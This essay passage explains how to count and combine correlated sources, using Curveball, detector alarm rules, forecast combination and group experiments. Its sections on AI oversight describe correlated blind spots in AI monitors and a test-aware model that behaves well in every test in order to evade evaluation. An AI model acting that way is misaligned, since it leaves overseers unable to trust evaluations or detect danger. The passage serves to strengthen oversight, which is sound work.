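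Powell told the Council that the eyewitness had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 technicians. Travel records later showed that the eyewitness, Curveball, was outside Iraq at the time. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

Five senior BND officials gave a different account of the error in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. They said they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. The BND had a reputation to protect, and the travel records are strong evidence that he lied about the accident, but his story could easily have become exaggerated as it went through two translations. Which account is right hardly matters for counting sources, because either a lie at the start or a later distortion would have affected all hundred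 reports.

### What partly independent sources are worth

In the invented case of the neighbour's radio, one intercepted order raised the odds of an attack from 1:20 to 8:20, a probability of 29 per cent. Suppose a second, equally reliable listening post also reports an order. If the two posts' errors are independent, the odds rise to 64:20, a probability of 76 per cent. If the second post only relayed what the first heard, the probability stays at 29 per cent.

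Most real sources fall somewhere between these cases. Many of the Iraqi exiles wanted the United States to invade, so they could make the same mistake without copying one another. The correlation, *r*, measures how far sources share their errors. It is 0 when one source's error does not help predict another's, and 1 when the errors rise and fall exactly together.

Suppose that *n* sources each estimate a quantity, such as the number of tanks in a forest. Each is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many cases, and each has the same error variance (its average squared error), written σ². Any two sources have correlation *r*. If an analyst takes the average of their estimates, its error variance has one term for each source and one for each ordered pair of sources:

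variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of *k* fully independent sources would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as accurate:

effective number of sources: k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five sources with a correlation of r = 0.5 are worth 5 divided by 3, or 1.67, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at that correlation no number of sources is worth more than two independent ones. The correction for attack prompts that come in families uses the same divisor.

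| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ. If ten analysts count tanks on the same blurred photograph, one may overlook a tank and another may count a truck as a tank, and these errors partly cancel out. The blur affects every count, so adding more analysts would not remove the error it causes.

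Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general form of the problem, in which the sources' errors jointly follow a normal distribution. They found that the upper bounds on the precision of dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explain this result geometrically and say that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little".

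An independent source is therefore worth looking for even when it is no better than the others. Adding a sixth source of the same kind to the five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises the effective number from 1.67 to 1.71. Adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs can raise it to 2.67 if the analyst gives the new source three times the weight of each of the others. A plain average of all six would raise it only to 2.25.

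The formula assumes that every source is equally accurate and every pair equally correlated. It also does not cover a bias that all the sources share in every case, which averaging cannot remove. Errors may also be more correlated when the stakes are high than in the ordinary times when the correlation was measured. For example, aerial photographs and prisoners' statements may go wrong for unrelated reasons for years, until an enemy sets out to fool both.

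### Why people miss repeated sources

Economists call the failure to allow for shared errors correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. Some participants saw all four. Others saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining the first computer's estimate with one of the others. These participants knew how the averages were made, so they could work out the four original estimates.

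Suppose the first computer's estimate is 100 and the other three are 40. The correct average is 55. The second group would see 100, 70, 70 and 70, and anyone who averaged those would answer 77.5. The first computer's estimate would then get five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Many participants made an error of this kind, though some corrected for the overlap well. Most of them could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing that a correction was needed, and directing their attention to the original estimates helped a great deal. This is more encouraging than the research on automated aids, where prompts to verify made no difference to flight crews. But the participants knew exactly how the messages overlapped, which analysts seldom do.

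*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports a similar effect with news articles. In four experiments, people were about as confident in a conclusion when the articles supporting it all relied on one primary source as when the articles relied on several. This happened even when they had just said that agreement among separate sources was more believable.

Later, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suspected that readers were unsure whether the different primary sources were independent. Two economists, for example, may have used the same data. When the researchers made the independence clear, people found several sources more convincing than one source repeated. So part of the illusion may be reasonable caution about how independent the sources were, and better labelling could remove some of it. Powell's listeners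 had no such label, because he introduced his four sources one by one and did not say how many reports each had given.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use several AI models as graders or monitors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed 33 per cent of the time.

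Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Monitors from two companies may therefore be less independent than they seem.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are, discounting the agreement two accurate models would show anyway. They found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it.

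The 60 per cent covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used as *r* in the formula. The correlation also depends on how often both models are wrong. Some of the agreement may come from the test, since a wrong option can be tempting to everybody, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer that counts as an error. The models were also given ordinary test questions, so the results do not show how often two monitors would overlook the same act of sabotage.

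A developer needs evidence that several AI monitors are independent before counting them as separate sources. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 5, for example, a model scored the results. If the scoring model shares a blind spot with the model under test, running thousands of investigations does not reduce it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends supervisors that differ in their models, evidence or methods, but warns that they may still overlook the same risks, so their agreement alone does not establish safety.

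### When one policy determines every test result

The tests themselves can share a fault even when different people write and grade them. If the model recognises that someone is testing it, it may behave well in all of them for the same reason. Kaur argues that this limits what any combination of such tests can reveal. The argument has three steps:

1. Whether the model is dangerous influences the policy it adopts once it infers that it is being tested.
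2. That policy determines how it responds in every test.
3. The tests can therefore reveal the policy, and can reveal the danger only as far as the policy does.

Kaur relies here on the data processing inequality, a theorem that if information passes through a chain of steps, no later step can restore what an earlier one lost. For instance, if dangerous and safe models adopt the same policy under test, a thousand different tests reveal no more about the danger than one.

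The effect is large even when recognition is unlikely. The dangerous model described earlier had a 10 per cent chance of recognising a test, and a 1 per cent chance of passing if it did not. Starting from even odds, one clean result (a likelihood ratio of 0.109) lowered the probability that the model was dangerous to about 10 per cent. Suppose the developer now runs three different tests of this kind and all three come back clean.

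If recognition is a separate matter in each test:

likelihood ratio = 0.109³ = 0.0013, so the probability of danger is 0.13%

If the model recognises either all of the tests or none of them:

likelihood ratio = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01³ = 0.10, so the probability of danger is 9.1%

In the second case, the two extra tests lower the probability of danger by less than one percentage point. A reader who assumed the tests were independent would think the model about 70 times less likely to be dangerous than it is.

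Kaur argues this but has no experiment to support it. The limit applies in full only if the model recognises every test and follows one policy in all of them. Real models seem less consistent, since Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned that it might be in a test far more often in one evaluation than in another. The limit doesn't apply to tests that the model fails to recognise. It is also weaker if the model imitates a safe model imperfectly, because small differences between their policies would show up over many tests.

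More tests of the same kind are therefore a poor solution. A developer would learn more from evidence that does not depend on the policy, such as records of what the model did in real use, or from an experiment that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested.

### A procedure for counting

The count should begin before anyone weighs the reports against one another, because people find it harder to discard a source once they have relied on it. The count has three parts.

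An analyst can count independent sources by tracing each report to its origin. This involves recording who or what made the original observation, and everyone who translated, summarised or graded it afterwards. Reports with the same origin count as one source. The record also shows where the same people handled reports with different origins. For AI tests, the equivalent is to list who wrote the prompts, which model graded the answers and which problem each test poses. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this for its tests of situational awareness.

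Tracing reports to their original sources takes time, and sometimes the records don't allow it. In 2005 US agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources each finished paper relied on, so nobody could easily find every conclusion that a discredited informant had affected. Services also hide their informants' identities to protect them, but they can at least say whether two reports come from the same person without naming them.

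**It helps to ask what single fault could make all the sources wrong.** For Curveball and the other exiles, it may have been the wish to please a government that might grant asylum or overthrow Saddam Hussein. For a set of AI tests, it might be a faulty grading model. Even a rough probability for the fault limits how strong the combined evidence can be. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one fault would produce all the alarming reports when there is no danger, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. Starting from odds of 1 to 20, no number of agreeing reports could then make the danger more likely than not. That would take evidence from a source the fault does not affect.

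**Estimate the correlation from past errors.** Suppose that two sources have reported on the same 200 cases, that each was wrong in 40 of them, and that both were wrong together in 24. If their errors were independent, they would have been wrong together in only about eight cases. For right-or-wrong reports, the correlation is

r = (share both wrong − product of the two error rates) / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

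where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates. Here that is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5, so as a rough guide the two are worth 1.33 independent sources. Short records will not support this calculation. With 20 cases, independent sources would be wrong together about once and these two about twice, and nobody could tell the difference.

Many organisations have no such record and must guess the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found that people's estimates of correlation improved somewhat with experience of the subject and training in the method, and that averaging the results of several methods could also help. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) reports gains from averaging over several people as well, with diminishing returns. A rough guess can still be useful. If assessors think the correlation among five sources is between 0.3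 and 0.6, the five are worth between about 1.5 and 2.3 independent ones.

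## Combining the sources into one judgement

An analyst has to combine the sources into one judgement, even though five sources may provide only as much information as two independent ones. The method depends on what the sources report. The analyst can average two counts of the tanks in a forest, but detectors that either raise an alarm or stay silent require a rule for how many alarms are enough.

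### Averaging two estimates

Suppose that one count of the tanks comes from aerial photographs and another from prisoners. Both are unbiased, and their errors are independent. The photographs are the better source, with an error variance of σ₁². The prisoners' error variance, σ₂², is *m* times as large. The plain average of the two counts has

variance of the average = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / 4 = σ₁² × (1 + m) / 4

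This is smaller than σ₁² whenever 1 + m is less than 4, so a plain average is more accurate than the better source unless the other's error variance is more than three times as large. Averaging therefore helps as long as the prisoners' typical error, measured in tanks rather than squared tanks, is less than about 1.73 times (the square root of three) that of the photographs.

The analyst can do better by giving the photographs more weight. If their weight is *w*, the combined variance is w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². Shifting a little weight from the prisoners to the photographs raises the first term at a rate of 2wσ₁² and lowers the second at a rate of 2(1 − w)σ₂². The total is lowest when the two rates are equal, which gives

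best weight on the photographs: w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

lowest variance = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger worked out how to weight forecasts by their past errors. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. In *Combining forecasts* (1989), Clemen credits them and Reid with developing the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

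If the photographs are typically wrong by 10 tanks, the formulas give these results:

| Prisoners' typical error | Photographs alone | Plain average | Best weight on the photographs | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 50% | 7.1 |
| 15 | 10 | 9.0 | 69% | 8.3 |
| 17.3 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 8.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 11.2 | 80% | 8.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 15.8 | 90% | 9.5 |

In the last row, adding the prisoners' reports to the photographs would only cut the analyst's typical error from 10 tanks to 9.5, even with perfect weights. If interrogation is slow or expensive, relying on the photographs alone is sensible. The plain average would be much worse than either the photographs alone or the perfectly weighted average.

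Relying on one source can also be nearly as good when the two sets of errors are correlated. With a correlation of *r*, the best weight becomes

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The weaker source's weight falls to zero when r equals σ₁/σ₂. With typical errors of 10 and 20 tanks, that happens at a correlation of 0.5. A second source has exactly this correlation if it repeats the first source's count and adds errors of its own. Such a source is also worthless under the informativeness principle. At higher correlations the best weight is negative, but few analysts will know the correlation well enough to risk using a negative weight.

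Correlation also makes the plain average less attractive. At a correlation of 0.5, the average beats the better source only if the other's error variance is less than 1.7 times as large. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) notes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly, which makes the factor of three for uncorrelated errors an upper limit in practice. To make forecasts more independent, the paper recommends using different data and different methods.

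### When the weights are uncertain

Nobody hands the analyst the true variances. She has to estimate them from past errors, and weights estimated in this way often do worse than a plain average. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain why. The formula for the best weights treats them as fixed, but an estimated weight depends on the accidents of a particular record, which adds an error of its own. If the weight is independent of the new estimates, the added variance is

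variance of the weight × variance of the difference between the two estimates

When the typical errors are 10 and 15 tanks, the best weight on the photographs is 0.69. The plain average uses 0.5, which is off by 0.19. An estimated weight improves on the plain average only if it is typically off by less than that.

A rough calculation, assuming that the errors follow bell curves, suggests that a handful of past cases is enough here for weights estimated from them to beat the plain average. With typical errors of 10 and 12 tanks it takes about 30 cases, and with 10 and 11 more than 100. Weighting also helps less when the sources are closer in quality. With errors of 10 and 11, perfect weights would reduce the typical error of the plain average by less than half a per cent.

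Claeskens and colleagues add that forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts. This can bias the combination even when both forecasts are unbiased, and it is then not guaranteed to beat the plain average or even one of the original forecasts. Their analysis also supports earlier advice to leave correlations out of estimated weights, because each additional estimated quantity makes the weights less stable.

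A plain average is a good default for sources of similar quality. Unequal weights make sense when one source has a clearly better record. An analyst without time to work out weights can drop a source that is plainly more than three times as variable as the best one.

### Choosing when averaging would do better

People often don't combine estimates. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009) in which people could revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. They chose one of the two estimates in close to 50 per cent of cases and averaged them in only about 20 per cent. In the remaining cases, they seem to have used some other weighting. According to Soll and Larrick's analysis, averaging works better in most situations, but choosing does when the difference in ability is large and easy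 to see. The advantage of choosing grows if both people share a bias, because averaging cannot cancel it.

Choosing one estimate is risky because it may be the less accurate one. Bednarik and Schultze compare choosing with weighting each estimate by its source's perceived ability, allowing for errors in that perception. Suppose a woman is exactly as accurate as her adviser but thinks her error variance is a third of his. She should weight the two estimates equally, but her belief leads her to give her own 75 per cent. This still reduces her variance by 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the plain average. Choosing her own estimate would not reduce it at all. Weighting did better than choosing or averaging over a wide range of differences in ability and errors in judging it. The analysis assumes that the two estimates are independent and unbiased, which favours both weighting and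 averaging.

People may choose one source instead of combining several partly because they misunderstand averaging. In Larrick and Soll's *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), many participants thought that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the typical estimate of the pair. That is true only when both estimates fall on the same side of the truth. If there are 100 tanks and the estimates are 90 and 130, the errors are 10 and 30, or 20 on average, but the average estimate of 110 is wrong by only 10. If the estimates are 110 and 130, the errors again average 20, and the average estimate of 120 is also wrong by 20. The misconception was less common when the experiment made it easier to see that estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth.

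Something like vanity also affects how people combine estimates. Strueder and Windschitl cite research showing that people strongly tend to average other people's forecasts. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, although they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. An analyst who has already committed to a figure is therefore probably the wrong person to combine it with the others.

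### How many alarms are enough

Suppose that three independent detectors each catch 70 per cent of dangers and raise a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe occasions. The organisation could act when any one of them raises an alarm, when two do, or only when all three do. The first rule misses a danger only if all three detectors miss it:

dangers caught by "any one" = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

false alarms from "any one" = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

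For "two of three", the chance of exactly two alarms has to be added to the chance of three:

dangers caught by "two of three" = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

false alarms from "two of three" = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If the danger is present on 1 per cent of occasions, then 10,000 occasions include 100 dangers and 9,900 safe cases:

| Rule | Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms in 10,000 occasions | False alarms in 10,000 occasions | Share of alarms that are real |
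|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% | 5% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 14.3% | 97 | 1,412 | 6% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 0.7% | 78 | 72 | 52% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.01% | 34 | 1 | 97% |

The "two of three" rule catches more dangers than a single detector and raises about a seventh as many false alarms. Each of the other two rules improves on a single detector in one of these respects and is worse in the other, so the choice among the three depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

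The cost of a miss is the extra harm that a danger does because nobody was warned. The cost of a false alarm includes the wasted response and also any harm done later because people have stopped taking alarms seriously. An organisation should act when

odds of danger × cost of a miss > cost of a false alarm

The odds depend on how many detectors have raised an alarm. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.05, or 14, and a detector's silence has a ratio of 0.3/0.95, or 0.32. One alarm and two silences have a ratio of only 1.4, because the silences almost cancel the alarm. Two alarms and one silence have a ratio of 62, and three alarms 2,744.

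Before any reports, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. After a single alarm they are 1.4 to 99, so acting on it is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 71 times as much as a false alarm. Acting on two alarms is worthwhile from a ratio of 1.6. "Two of three" is therefore the best rule for cost ratios between 1.6 and 71, and "any one" is best above that. (Above about 3,100, the organisation should act even when all three detectors are silent, which usually means taking a permanent precaution.)

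The base rate matters as much as the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If the danger is present on 10 per cent of occasions instead of 1 per cent, a miss only has to be about 6.5 times as harmful as a false alarm for a single alarm to justify action.

An organisation can also use different rules for different responses. A false alarm may waste an hour of someone's time if the response is to read a transcript or send a drone, but it may cost millions if the response is to mobilise reserves or withdraw an AI model. One alarm can then trigger the small check, while the larger response waits for a second alarm or for the result of that check. In October 2023, Israeli commanders could have raised their army's readiness on much weaker evidence than they would have needed to launch an attack of their own.

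### A blind spot that all the detectors share

The figure of 97.3 per cent depends on the detectors missing different dangers. Suppose instead that none of the three can detect a particular fifth of all dangers, such as attacks ordered by courier. Each still catches 70 per cent overall, so it must catch 87.5 per cent of the other dangers (0.7 divided by 0.8). If their misses are otherwise independent, then

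dangers caught by "any one" = 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³) = 79.8%

The share of dangers that all three miss rises from 2.7 per cent to 20.2 per cent, although no single detector has become any worse. The other rules change as well:

| Rule | Dangers caught, independent misses | Dangers caught, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| All three | 34.3% | 53.6% |

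The "all three" rule catches more than before because the detectors now agree more often. The advantage of "any one" over "two of three" shrinks from 19 percentage points to three, but "any one" still produces 20 times as many false alarms. At a base rate of 1 per cent, "any one" is now the better rule only if a miss is more than about 400 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 71 times. An organisation that adopted "any one" because it assumed the detectors were independent could be dealing with many false alarms for very little extra protection.

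Adding more detectors of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth would raise the share of dangers caught by at least one detector from 79.8 to just under 80 per cent, and no number of them could raise it above 80. A much weaker detector without their blind spot, which caught only 30 per cent of dangers of every kind, independently of the others, would raise the share to almost 86 per cent.

The organisation's own records may not show the problem. If it learns of a danger only when at least one detector catches it, it never counts the dangers in the blind spot. Each detector then appears to catch about 88 per cent of dangers (70 divided by 79.8), and the three together appear to catch all of them. Their misses also look independent, because they are independent among the dangers the organisation knows about. The organisation can discover the blind spot only when it learns of a danger in some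 other way, through a disaster or a planted test.

Someone combining sources has to look for differences in how they work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence, including test results, analysis of a model's mechanisms, expert judgement and data from real use. Choosing from several families is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee that the sources are independent. A model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead both the testers and the experts who base their opinions on the tests.

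### When the sources disagree

Averaging is suitable for two counts of the same tanks, or for probabilities that several people have assigned after reading the same evidence, but not for probabilities based on separate evidence. In the earlier example of two listening posts, each intercept alone gave a 29 per cent probability of an attack. Their average is also 29 per cent, but if the posts' errors are independent, the two intercepts together support a probability of 76 per cent. The analyst has to multiply the likelihood ratios because the second intercept is new evidence, not a second opinion about the first.

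When sources give estimates, the size of their disagreement shows whether averaging them makes sense. If two independent counts each have a typical error of 10 tanks, they will typically differ by the square root of 200, or about 14. Counts of 100 and 120 are therefore compatible, and 110 is a sensible estimate. Counts of 100 and 200 differ by about seven times the typical amount. Ordinary error will almost never produce such a gap, so at least one source is not working as the analyst believed, or the sources are counting different things. There may be 100 real tanks and 100 dummies, or a second unit may have arrived between the counts, and in either case the average of 150 would be wrong.

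Conflicting alarms need the same treatment. Rather than ask which source to believe, the analyst can ask what would have to be happening for both reports to be accurate. In an invented example, an enemy could attack by a route that a sensor watches or by one that it doesn't. One source raises an alarm. The sensor shows nothing unusual, which is reassuring about the first route only:

| | No attack | Attack by the watched route | Attack by the other route |
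|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of the alarm | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the sensor shows nothing unusual | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Probability after both reports | 80.5% | 3.4% | 16.1% |

To get the last row, the analyst multiplies the three figures in each column and divides each product by the sum of all three products. The probability of some kind of attack has risen from 10 to 19.5 per cent, and most of that probability is now for an attack by the unwatched route.

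An analyst who treated "an attack" as a single possibility, and assumed that the sensor would detect it, would instead multiply 10 per cent by 90 per cent and then by 5 per cent. Her probability of attack would fall to 5 per cent. Both analysts count both reports, but the second lets the reassuring one cancel an alarm it has no bearing on. Officers made a similar mistake on the night before the Hamas attack, when they weighed the fighters' visible phones against the activated SIM cards.

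People who don't work through the possibilities tend to resolve a conflict in favour of what they already think. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, participants made an estimate, saw two, four or eight other opinions, and then revised it. They gained substantially from the advice, but they heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own. Discounting a report that is far from the rest of the group is sometimes good statistics, since an outlier may well be wrong, but these participants discounted opinions for being far from their own. A fair reason for discounting a report would apply equally if the report had agreed with the analyst.

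If the sources still conflict after all this, the estimate should show the disagreement. A commander who reads only "30 per cent" can't tell whether every source pointed to a moderate risk or whether one pointed to an imminent attack and two to none. The second situation calls for collecting more evidence that could distinguish between the explanations.

### Fifty analysts and a captured stranger

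The arithmetic shows what combining can achieve under stated assumptions, but few experiments have tested it with intelligence analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British analysts to estimate the probability that a man from an invented region belonged to each of its four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent), how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had.

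Half the analysts, chosen at random, used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard method that Western intelligence services use to combine evidence. The analyst draws up a table of hypotheses and evidence, scores how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method doesn't count evidence for a hypothesis or prompt analysts to use base rates.

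The method's users were much better than the others at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. They were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent, with an average total of 177 per cent for the method's users and 154 per cent for the rest.

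Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers improved accuracy more. The average error across all 50 analysts was 23 points. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent reduced it to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 reduced it to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few analysts, and adding another after the third brought no statistically significant improvement. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent was no more accurate than a plain average.

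This is weaker support for averaging than it appears. The researchers found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, because random answers average about 25 per cent for each tribe. By the researchers' standard, the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent, so answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points. Just repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given an average error of 9.5 points, almost as low as that of the combined judgement of 50 analysts who also had 12 further pieces of evidence.

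Averaging the analysts' answers did improve the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, while averaging random numbers did not, so the answers contained some real information. But everyone in the experiment saw the same evidence, so it tested the value of adding readers rather than sources. An organisation with one unreliable informant would still have only one source if 50 people read his reports.

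### A prediction market and the analysts' reports

A prediction market combines judgements through trading. Participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared such a market inside the US intelligence agencies with 41 intelligence reports by leading experts from several agencies. They drew 99 forecasting questions from the reports and posted them on the market, where people traded with points instead of money.

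The reports mostly expressed probability in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the figures they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and the reports' figures were 42 points away. The market had later information, but when the analysts adjusted the reports' figures for recent events, they were still 39 points away. The market's lead was also no larger on questions posted long after the report.

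Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and questioned this conclusion. Before opening each report, the readers had recorded their own forecasts. Mandel scored these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, for which lower is better:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
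| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

The readers working alone were about as accurate as the market. After reading the reports they were slightly more accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. Their estimates of what a report implied tended to follow their own opinions. Mandel concludes that the study had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts, and that much of the reports' apparent error may have come from turning prose into numbers.

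His objection is convincing. The study shows that a reader would have got more accurate probabilities from the market than from trying to extract them from the reports, but not that several hundred traders knew more than the people who wrote the reports. The final row is the closest thing in the study to a test of adding a source, since each reader combined a personal forecast with a report. The updated forecasts were better in 113 cases and worse in 91, which is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

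*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* rejects the well-known claim that "superforecasters", people picked for their forecasting records, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30 per cent. Part of the advantage came from how the forecasts were combined, because the comparison set the best method of combining the superforecasters' answers against the analysts' prediction market.

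A market's design also affects its accuracy. In an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov (2024) compared markets where people trade with one another and markets where an automatic dealer always offers a price. The markets with a dealer were more accurate, especially on questions with few traders. Many questions in an intelligence service would attract few traders, so the design matters there.

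These studies compare ways of combining people's judgements. None of them compares an organisation that relies on one channel, such as intercepts, with one that draws on several. The flight-simulator experiments come closer, because the gauges were a separate source from the automated aid, but the experiments tested only one kind of task.

### What a collection of failures can't reveal

Historians wrote about the Ardennes, Yom Kippur, Curveball and October 2023 because something went badly wrong. Collecting more such cases would not show how often reliance on one source fails, because it would leave out the times when that reliance worked.

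Suppose an agency makes 1,000 judgements. It bases 800 on one source, and 2 per cent of those fail. It bases the other 200 on several sources, and 4 per cent of those fail, perhaps because people consult more sources when a question is hard. The agency then has 16 failures based on one source and eight based on several. Someone who studied only the 24 failures would find that two-thirds involved a single source and might conclude that single sources were the problem, although judgements based on one source failed half as often.

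Successful reliance on one source is recorded less often than failure, because nobody holds an inquiry when a privileged source gives no warning and nothing happens. Some successes are famous, such as the decrypts before Midway or the informant in the New York bomb plot, but historians selected those cases too. Ultra was right far more often than it was misleading. A staff officer reviewing its record in November 1944 would have found good reasons to trust it, and the later surprise does not prove that his trust was unreasonable.

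The case histories are better evidence of how reliance goes wrong when it does. They can show that a commander didn't know his listening devices were off, or that analysts counted one man's story many times. Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence. Patton's headquarters and Bradley's received the same decrypts in the same week and handled them differently, and the US agencies wrote a more cautious estimate of Iraq's biological weapons before Curveball than after him. But each of these is a single comparison, and the two sides also differed in other ways.

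An organisation that wanted to estimate how often reliance on one source succeeds would have to record its judgements, and the sources behind them, before the outcomes are known. It would need about 1,100 judgements based on one source and as many based on several to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2 and 4 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. It would also have to compare questions of similar difficulty, or the hard questions would make the use of several sources look worse than it is. An intelligence service might take decades to collect that many judgements on matters as serious as war. AI developers could do it much sooner, because they frequently make similar decisions about whether a monitor's alarm is real.

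## Organising people so that every source is heard

The arithmetic of combining sources assumes that one person has all the reports. In most organisations, different people hold different reports and have to tell one another what they know. They often don't, even when they are in the same room and all want the right answer.

### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The other facts in the profiles were neutral. When every student read all the facts, 15 of 18 groups chose A.

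For the other groups, the researchers divided the facts. Each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two students read the same two. In 21 of these groups, each student also read all four of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. In the other 17, half the students read material favouring B and half read material favouring C. The students could still have rebuilt the full profiles by talking, and the researchers had warned them that others might know things they didn't. Only seven of these 38 groups chose A. All seven happened to include at least two students who had preferred him before the discussion.

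Simple chance can explain part of this. Suppose that a student who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. A fact known to one student then comes up 30 per cent of the time, but a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). In the groups whose material favoured B, the discussion would look like this:

| Candidate | Good points in the full profile | Bad points in the full profile | Good points mentioned, on average | Bad points mentioned, on average |
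|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A group can therefore turn against the best candidate without anyone being biased. With a 90 per cent chance of mentioning each fact, the students would bring up about seven of A's good points and all four bad ones, and A would look best again. The real students were probably biased as well. After the discussion they remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of the students had already known those points.

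Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 studies of such tasks. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it. In Stasser and Titus's experiment they were about 4.5 times less likely. The same article notes that larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on what everyone knows, so inviting more people to the meeting is a poor remedy.

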